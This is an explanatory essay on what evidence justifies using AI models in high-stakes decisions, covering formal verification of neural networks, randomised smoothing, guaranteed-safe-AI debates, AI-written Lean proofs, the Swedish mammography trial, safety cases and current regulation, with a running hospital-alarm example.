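A formal proof establishes that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. It requires no sample or estimate of how often each input occurs, and it allows no exceptions, unlike the 90% guarantee of conformal prediction. A test can easily miss a rare fault, such as the one that appears only when the blood-pressure field is blank. A proof about all possible charts would have to cover those with blank fields, so no valid proof would exist if the model had the fault.

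### A small proof

Suppose a tiny version of the hospital's alarm has two inputs, a patient's breathing rate *x*<sub>1</sub> and blood pressure *x*<sub>2</sub>, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. A hidden unit computes max(0, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), the score is that number minus 0.4, and the software pages a nurse if the score is above 0. One patient's readings are 0.5 and 0.2, but each could be off by up to 0.1. Could errors within that range change the decision?

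1. The true *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.6, so 2*x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The true *x*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.1 and 0.3, so 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These numbers are positive, so taking the maximum with 0 leaves them as they are.
3. Subtracting 0.4 gives a score between 0.1 and 0.7.

The score is above 0 throughout that range, so the software pages a nurse for each of the infinitely many combinations of readings in it.

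The proof shows that the decision is constant across these readings, but not that it is right. If everyone with such readings is healthy and has just climbed the stairs, the proof guarantees a false alarm for all of them.

### How verifiers handle larger networks

Interval bounds are often too loose. For example, we could add a second hidden unit, max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub>), to the alarm and define the score as the first unit minus the second plus 0.05. The first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.6, so the lower bound on the score is −0.05, which doesn't prove that the score is positive. The bound is loose because it combines *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 in the first unit with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 in the second, and no patient can have both values.

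One remedy is to keep each unit as a formula in the inputs. Both units are positive here, so the score is (2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) − *x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.05 = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.05, which is at least 0.15. Another is to split the range of *x*<sub>1</sub> and apply the interval method to each half. The score is at least 0.05 when *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.5, and at least 0.15 when it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Together, these bounds prove the claim.

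The leading verifiers combine these ideas, under the names of linear bound propagation and branch and bound. The difficult units are those whose input *z* might be negative or positive, because max(0, *z*) then has a bend in it. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, a verifier can replace the bend with a straight upper limit:

$$\max(0,z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

If the bounds from approximating a unit are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on, and no longer needs to approximate that unit. Splitting *k* units this way can produce 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases.

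In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that shows where the difficulty comes from. Each starts as a logic puzzle. The solver is given a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. A puzzle with *v* variables and *c* conditions becomes a network with *c* + 2*v* hidden units, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes the network output 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

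Many networks that people actually want to verify are easier than the worst case. The competition covered networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million, with properties such as these:

| Network | Parameters | What a verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys safety rules over whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
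| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Small sensor changes have limited effects, and the estimate moves in the right direction |
| Learned components of computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within a limit, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change, from a single one to the whole image |

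The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found an input that violates it in 1,182. This rate can't be generalized to other networks, because the people who proposed the problems decided which ones to include, in some cases removing the easy ones, and set the time limits.

Even networks trained to be provably stable can be hard to verify. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems and left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of the problems for one network. The training also lowers accuracy. One of the six gave the right label for 83.5% of small photographs, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that changing the colour values by up to 2/255 would not alter the label. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2%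 and 35.5%. Language models are much larger still, and LLaMA2-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as the image classifier VGG16.

A verifier is a program and can itself be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid example. The winner did so once. Another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Real computers round, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

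### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works on networks that are too large for these tools. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard analysis in 2019. Instead of asking the network about one photograph, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and takes the label that wins the most votes. Two photographs that differ only slightly have almost the same noisy copies, so the vote can't differ much between them. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies (more than half) get the winning label, then the vote is the same for every photograph within a distance of

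$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". By the 3/*n* rule, *p* is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. The certified distance is then 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. If *p* were actually below 99.7%, a sample this good could still occur up to 5% of the time, and the certified distance would be larger than the formula supports. Testing more copies can make that chance tiny but can't remove it.

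The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and heavy noise makes photographs harder to recognise. The distance of 1.37 is also small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a VGG16 image, it allows each value to change by slightly less than 1/255.

### What nobody can write down

All of these image certificates concern whether an answer changes. To prove that the answers are right, a verifier would need a condition on colour values that holds for images containing a pedestrian and fails for all others. Nobody knows how to write such a condition, because a pedestrian may be a child in a costume, someone in a wheelchair, or a pair of legs below a van door. Proofs of stability avoid this problem by starting with a photograph that a person has labelled and extending the label to photographs that are almost identical. This doesn't work for a new image from a car's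 camera, because nobody has labelled it.

Requiring stability everywhere would not help. Many tiny changes can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one without a pedestrian, and a correct classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. The specification would have to exempt the images near that point, and identifying them would mean solving the original problem.

Engineers sometimes use another network to define the images that a proof covers. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator produces a camera image of a car at a given distance, with four other numbers varying the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can then try to prove that the estimate is close to the given distance for a range of settings. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

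Text needs a similar substitute. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each example question, software generates rephrasings, and a language model turns each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out rephrasings that the software didn't generate. Detecting this one question is also a far narrower task than judging whether a piece of advice is good.

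A partial specification can be wrong too. The hospital might ask for a proof that faster breathing never lowers a patient's risk if the rest of the chart stays the same. But very slow breathing can be a sign of an opioid overdose. An alarm that met the specification at every breathing rate would have to rate a patient taking six breaths a minute as no more at risk than the same patient taking 15.

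### Where a specification does exist

Formal proof is most useful where people can state what they want in terms of the model's own inputs and outputs. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe two aircraft, such as their distance and speeds, and chooses among five pieces of advice. Engineers check ten properties, one of which is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The earliest proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

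Such a proof covers the advice at a single moment. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move and what the pilots do. A controller's specification therefore has to include the machine it controls. In one benchmark, the task is to verify that a controller keeps a small flying drone stable, meaning roughly that the drone returns to its target state from anywhere in a stated region. The benchmark represents the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate it, so a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

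Berghoff and colleagues recommended keeping safety-critical networks as small as the task permits and dividing large ones into modules that people can check separately. They also warned that a formal guarantee holds for only one version of a model, so the hospital would need new proofs each time it retrained the alarm.

Another approach is to verify what a model produces instead of the model itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The person then needs to trust only a small proof checker. Tegmark also conjectures that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will be able to convert more of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which would be easier to verify than the network.

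Vericoding already works for some real software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and then proved the translation correct. The central requirement is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. AI Engineer (2026) points out that the theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit missing from the plain-language requirement. The requirement is also incomplete on its own, because a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it.

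*Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) describes a later test that ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. According to *Who Watches the Watchers*, one was in the part that reads archive files, where nobody had proved anything. The other was in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, and every Lean proof assumes that this code is correct. The hospital's alarm would have a similar gap if engineers verified the network but not the software that copies readings into it.

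### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

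Suppose a network decides how much of a drug a pump gives a patient each hour. The specification is that the patient's body must never contain more than 50 mg. The world model is that the body removes at least 20% of the drug every hour. Engineers add a limiter that caps each dose at 10 mg. If the amount *A* is at most 50 mg before an hour passes, then after the next dose it is at most

$$0.8\,A+10\le 0.8\times 50+10=50.$$

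A patient who starts below the limit therefore stays below it, whatever the network does. We can know this without understanding or testing the network, which is a large part of the framework's appeal.

Suppose a patient's failing kidneys remove only 10% of the drug an hour. If the network gives the maximum dose each time, the amount passes 50 mg at the seventh dose and approaches 100 mg. The proof contains no error, but its world model is false for this patient.

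In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this kind of failure is hard to avoid because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the point about biology, where researchers still don't know what much of our genetic material does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety, and expects that developers who restricted themselves to it would lose out to those building more general systems.

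*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. The pump's world model, for example, contains no chemistry, only the share of the drug that the kidneys remove each hour. If the engineers lower that share from 20% to a more cautious 10%, the proof also covers the patient with failing kidneys, but the cap has to fall to 5 mg, since 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. A patient whose healthy kidneys remove 20% an hour would then level off at 25 mg, which may be too little to work.

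So caution can make up for ignorance, but it makes the system less useful, and how much less depends on the task. The loss is acceptable for many pumps, brakes and power limits, where a few measurable quantities determine the harm. For a system that gives medical advice to the public, the world model would have to cover what people do after reading the advice. No one can set limits on that behavior narrow enough to prove much while still letting the system say anything useful. In either case, the world model describes an open system, so nobody can prove it true. Engineers have to support it with measurements, which are subject to the same doubts as any other record.

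### Proofs written by AI

Dickson's critics also argue that formal methods have been rare because proofs took so much work, and that AI is changing this. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports them on that point. In September, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People had expected the proof to take years. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. AI agents working under Axiom's staff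 wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed repair.

The models that wrote these proofs are probabilistic, and many of their attempts failed. But Lean checks each step and would reject a bad one whoever wrote it, so people can rely on a proof that passes, even from an unreliable model, without any record of the model's past performance.

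Even when software has checked a proof, the statement being proved still needs checking. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that error because nobody could prove the statement, but they might miss an error that made a statement easier to prove. For Fermat's theorem, software confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement as in Mathlib, a library that human experts check. But the statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main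 theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The checker can also have faults. The Lean (2026) release notes for July describe a bug that let a specially built program get any statement accepted, including false ones. Lean's developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say that an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, had exploited the bug. They pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. A second, independently written checker did not have the bug, so running several checkers makes such errors less likely to get through.

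Verification takes much less labour when AI can write the proofs, and AI can also help to build the tools. Two people used an AI coding assistant to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 network competition. But there is no agreed statement of what a good medical alarm does, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says centuries before anyone proved it. The hospital could have an AI try to prove hundreds of rules about every new version of its model, for example that it pages a nurse whenever the oxygen reading is below 85%, whatever else is in the chart. Doctors would have to supply the rules, and rules like this one would leave out many of the patients who deteriorate.

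## What evidence supports use in a high-stakes decision

The hospital still has to decide whether to switch the alarm on. The alarm's record, a statistical guarantee or a proof may each support that decision, but the hospital has to compare the alarm with what it would do without it. Evidence is valid for a decision if it supports using the model this way, in this setting, rather than the available alternative.

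Evidence that the alarm finds most deteriorating patients supports sending a nurse to check the patients it flags, but not sending the others home, where no nurse would be nearby to notice a miss. The alarm may add nothing if nurses already find the same patients with a one-page scoring rule.

### From a test score to a decision

Psychologists and educators met this problem with exams. A high score in algebra may show that a pupil knows algebra without showing that she would make a good engineer. They developed validity theory to work out what else must be true before someone can draw a given conclusion from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine learning and write the structure as

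$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models, *A* the added assumptions and *I* the conclusion. Bolder conclusions need more assumptions:

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the model and of each other, come from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
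| It will do as well on related datasets | Performance holds up when the data, the exact problem or the measure changes |
| It is good at the task itself | The test problem, data and measure represent the task |
| People should act on its output | The rule for acting reflects the benefits and harms, is fair across groups, and has no worse side effects than other rules |

When researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore stronger evidence of which model is better than of any model's error rate. A hospital can choose between two models on that evidence, but it needs the error rate to decide whether to use either.

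Evidence can also support leaving a model unused. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes for American 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed about 4,200 families since the children were born. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23, for predicting a household's material hardship. Freiesleben and Zezulka think agencies that allocate help by such predictions should expect low accuracy. They don't conclude that lives are unpredictable, since the survey had three times as many variables as families and left out things that mattered, such as one child's supporters outside the family.

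Coston and colleagues start earlier, by asking whether anyone should build a model for the decision at all. They object to checklists of everything a team must do before release, because using one presupposes that release will follow. At a minimum, they require a model to be valid (it predicts what its users think it predicts, in the real setting), to fit the values of the people it affects, and to be reliable across times, places and users. They put validity first because a model that predicts the wrong thing is hard to make fair.

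Their most useful suggestion is to imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, decide what to ask it, and compare that question with what the data measure. The hospital would ask whether a patient will come to harm tonight if nobody intervenes. Its data show who died or went to intensive care, so a patient whom a nurse rescued on the ward is counted as never having been in danger.

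Coston and colleagues also want evidence that the inputs are plausibly connected to the outcome. Nobody can supply this evidence for each pixel of an X-ray, but the best evidence for using an opaque model in medicine comes from a trial that did not rely on showing such a connection.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings.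 The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

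An interim analysis had found that the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial answers several doubts without requiring anyone to know how the software reaches its scores. Women were assigned to groups at random, so the groups were alike in age, breast density and everything else except how radiologists read the mammograms. The follow-up covered women whom screening had cleared, so it could expose a system that missed cancers. If the software used a shortcut, the results already include its effects, and radiologists using the software still found a larger share of the cancers. This is the reliabilist's strongest case, because the trial measured what happened to patients and compared it with outcomes under the real alternative.

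The 12% reduction in interval cancers that ecancer reports is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had set a 20% increase as the most they would accept, so they could conclude that AI was not substantially worse, though not that it was better.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. If the groups had about the same number of cancers to begin with, most of the extra ones would not have appeared in that time. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the explanation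 that AI found cancers earlier, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round will be a good test of this, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group. The published results don't show whether fewer women died.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI with pairs of radiologists who didn't, so it provides no evidence for letting the software read mammograms alone.

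### Other scanners, other women, later versions

The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A different study shows why those limits matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system identified 54.1% of the women who had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the other women, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist.

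The mammogram-reading software would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when their images came from an older scanner, and 10.9% when they came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues then ran the software on new mammograms at 12 sites in London, without affecting anyone's care, using a threshold they had set with data from 2016. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they raised the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

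The software ranked women by risk about as well as before, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The problem was the threshold, and a hospital that had relied on the ranking score would have discovered this when its clinics became crowded.

Kelly and colleagues did not find the AI clearly worse than the first reader in any subgroup they examined, which is reassuring, but the evidence was limited. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity could have been anywhere from equal to the first reader's to 16 percentage points lower. At the study's overall cancer rate, a group that size would include about 20 cancers, too few to determine whether the AI misses more of them than the first reader does.

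The Swedish result is also specific to the software version used in the trial. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran an older and a newer version of the same product, Transpara, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. It also gave that score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, up from 774.

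The new version moved 23 of the 200 interval cancers into the top score category and 24 out of it, changing the result for almost a quarter of these women. Because these moves nearly cancelled out, the number with the highest score only fell from 90 to 89. A hospital that adopted the new version because of the trial would be assuming that such changes do no harm on balance. The higher scores for other cancers support that assumption, but Larsen and colleagues compared scores on old images, and those scores did not affect anyone's care.

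### Which doubt each method answers

| Method | Doubt it reduces | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | The model depends on something peculiar to the place that supplied its training data | The next place may differ from both |
| Stress tests | The model fails under a condition that somebody can name | Conditions that nobody thought of |
| Results by subgroup | A good average hides a group for whom the model fails | Small groups, and groups that the data don't identify |
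| Silent running | Today's patients, equipment or data differ from those in the tests | How staff will act on the output |
| Randomised trial | Using the model is no better than current practice | Other settings, later versions and rare harms |
| Examining internals | The model uses a shortcut | Mechanisms that the examiners miss |
| Staged release | A fault harms many people before anyone notices | Harms too rare or too slow to appear on a small scale |
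| Monitoring | Conditions change after release | Failures whose outcomes arrive late or never |
| Human review | A wrong output leads straight to a wrong action | Errors that leave nothing to notice, and reviewers who trust the model too much |

These methods add less evidence to one another when they share assumptions. If a second hospital records outcomes in the same faulty way as the first, its results will appear to confirm the first hospital's mistake, and so will the results of every method that uses those outcomes.

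Checking why a model gave its answer can be simpler than examining its internal values. Kelly and colleagues checked where on the image the Google system had marked a suspected cancer. Of the future interval cancers that it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact site in 58%. A count of correct answers would include the 12% in which its mark would have directed a radiologist to the wrong breast.

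Monitoring works best for problems that show up quickly. Within two weeks, it was clear that the system in London would recall too many women. A missed cancer may stay hidden until the next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Kelly and colleagues also found that the women screened differed greatly from week to week, and their whole silent run included only 73 cancers, so a sudden halving of the detection rate would be hard to tell from a fortnight in which fewer of the women screened had cancer.

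### Whether human reviewers catch errors

People often answer doubts about a model by promising that a human will check its output. The protection this gives depends on how often the human notices a wrong output, which few institutions have measured.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their answers were right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%. The researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the suggestions wrong, and no patient's health was at stake, so these aren't the rates for an ordinary clinic. But they do show that qualified people can defer to a wrong suggestion on the task they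 trained for. The doctors who approved enrolments in Obermeyer's study of the cost-based algorithm likewise corrected little of its bias.

Courts have made human review their main safeguard. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts, including one that took effect in June 2026. Where a judge adopts that rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Under the rules, lawyers are also expected to know the limits of their tools, but Williams found no body of evidence from which they could learn those limits. Williams argues that the legal system relies on training, checklists and signatures when it should rely on error rates.

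Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a relevant case that the software left out. A reader can catch an invented case by looking up every case in the document, but can find a missing one only by redoing the research. The hospital's alarm has the same weakness. A nurse who is paged needlessly sees that the patient is healthy, but when the alarm fails to go off for a dying patient, there is no output to review.

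Human review therefore helps most when reviewers have a reason to check a case regardless of the model's output. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the software rated low-risk. The trial also measured the software and its reviewers together, so its results already accounted for how many errors the reviewers caught.

### Safety cases

All this evidence has to come together in one judgement. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which sets out a claim, an argument for why the claim should be true, and the evidence for each step. A short one for the hospital might read:

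| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this hospital's general wards, adding the alarm to the nurses' usual checks causes no more serious harm than the checks alone |
| Argument | The alarm can only add a visit from a nurse. It could cause harm if false alarms kept nurses from other patients, or if nurses relied on it and checked less |
| Evidence | Tests showing that the software can't silence other alarms; the number of pages per shift in a silent run; logs of nurses' checks before and after the alarm starts |

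The argument doesn't depend on the model being accurate. An alarm that paged nurses at random twice a week would satisfy this claim, so the hospital needs a second claim, with its own evidence, that the alarm does some good. Separating the two claims is useful because the hospital can establish the first with much less data.

Writing the argument down also lets other people challenge it. A doctor might point out that a false alarm can lead to more than a visit, since the team may move the patient to intensive care or give a drug with side effects. The hospital would then have to add evidence about unnecessary treatment or weaken the claim.

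A safety case is weak evidence unless people have tried hard to find what is wrong with it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They relied on that record when they should have been examining whether the aircraft was safe.

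### What the rules now require

For American banks, the main text since 2011 had been a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. It divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Where theory is of little help, banks may compare the model with others or use measures of how interpretable it is.
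- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. It notes that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, emphasises in its notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents.

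In November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework for examiners that covers those systems. ("Super intelligence" is an executive order's term for what people usually call artificial intelligence.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

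Medical devices face binding rules. Most AI devices reach the American market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually does not require a randomised trial. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes to a device in advance. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that such a plan describe each change, the tests that the new version must pass and the risks. The guidance does not recommend stating how many individual results an update to a device such as Transpara may reverse, although the plan would be a natural place to do so.

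The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable and representative data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number, the gap Levy and Perl complained about. It calls for the people overseeing a system to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but sets no rate at which they must catch its errors. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

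These texts mostly require people to look for evidence and record what they find, and leave someone to judge whether it is enough. None of them would require a hospital or a bank to run a trial like the Swedish one.

### Where the methods run out

Randomised trials become impractical as the harm gets rarer. Interval cancer affected about one woman in 600, and a trial of nearly 106,000 women could not establish whether AI reduced it. A trial is hopeless for an accident that happens once in a million uses. Engineers can study more common events that lead to the accident, as Waymo does with serious injuries, but they must then justify the link between the two. They can also limit the damage with a simple, verifiable mechanism, like the cap on the drug pump. If no such mechanism is possible and the harm would be catastrophic, no method in the table can show that the model is safe enough.

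Some decisions have no comparable past cases. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. Even if the system had never raised a false alarm before, it had no record of real attacks, so nobody could have measured how often it would detect one. The same evidence is missing for a model that advises on whether to start or escalate a war. Past crises are few and differ in important ways, and simulations test the model against their designers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves. Users can have good reasons to let such a model gather or check information, but its record can't justify letting it make the decision.

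General-purpose language models pose a different problem because users keep finding new uses for them. To say that a model is safe for anything people might ask, a tester would need to know what they will ask. Developers try to avoid this problem by measuring general abilities such as legal reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that a test of a general ability needs a tested theory of what the ability is and which behaviours reveal it, and that psychologists have found such theories hard enough to develop for humans. Without such a theory, a test may leave out part of the ability or reward something unrelated, such as familiarity with the style of the questions.

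The workable approach is to test a general model on a particular job. A hospital could test a language model on summarising discharge letters, keeping the model version and instructions fixed. Doctors could compare a random sample of its summaries with the full notes to find both omissions and invented details. The results would be good evidence of how well the model summarises discharge letters at that hospital, but very little evidence about whether it should answer patients' questions about chest pain.

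### A verdict on the hospital's alarm

The perfect record on 1,000 patients is enough to rule out a model that often fails on similar patients, but it doesn't justify using the model to page nurses. The record includes too few patients who deteriorated, doesn't show whether the model relies on fast breathing or on the nurses' extra readings, and lists the wrong outcome for some patients over 85.

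The hospital can address most of these problems at fairly low cost. Doctors should first reread the notes of a sample of older patients and correct any outcomes that were recorded wrongly. The hospital should then test the model on past patients who had only one of the two signs, and on charts with blank fields. If fast breathing doesn't affect the model's prediction when nurses haven't taken extra readings, the hospital should reject the model, even if its average performance is good.

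If the model passes, the next step is a silent run. With 50,000 admissions a year, three months would bring about 12,500 patients, of whom about 575 would deteriorate. If the model missed none of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.5%. The hospital could also count how often the alarm would have paged each ward, and score the one-page rule on the same patients. Because the alarm pages no one during the run, some patients will suffer harm that a page could have prevented if the model is good, which is a reason to set the length of the run and the passing marks in advance, and to end it on time.

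An alarm that passes and finds patients whom the one-page rule would miss is worth using as an addition to the nurses' checks. The hospital doesn't need to understand the model better first, since its staff would still be looking at every patient. It should introduce the alarm one ward at a time, in random order, to compare wards with and without the alarm. It should also monitor whether nurses start checking less often, which would undermine both the safety case and any later training data.

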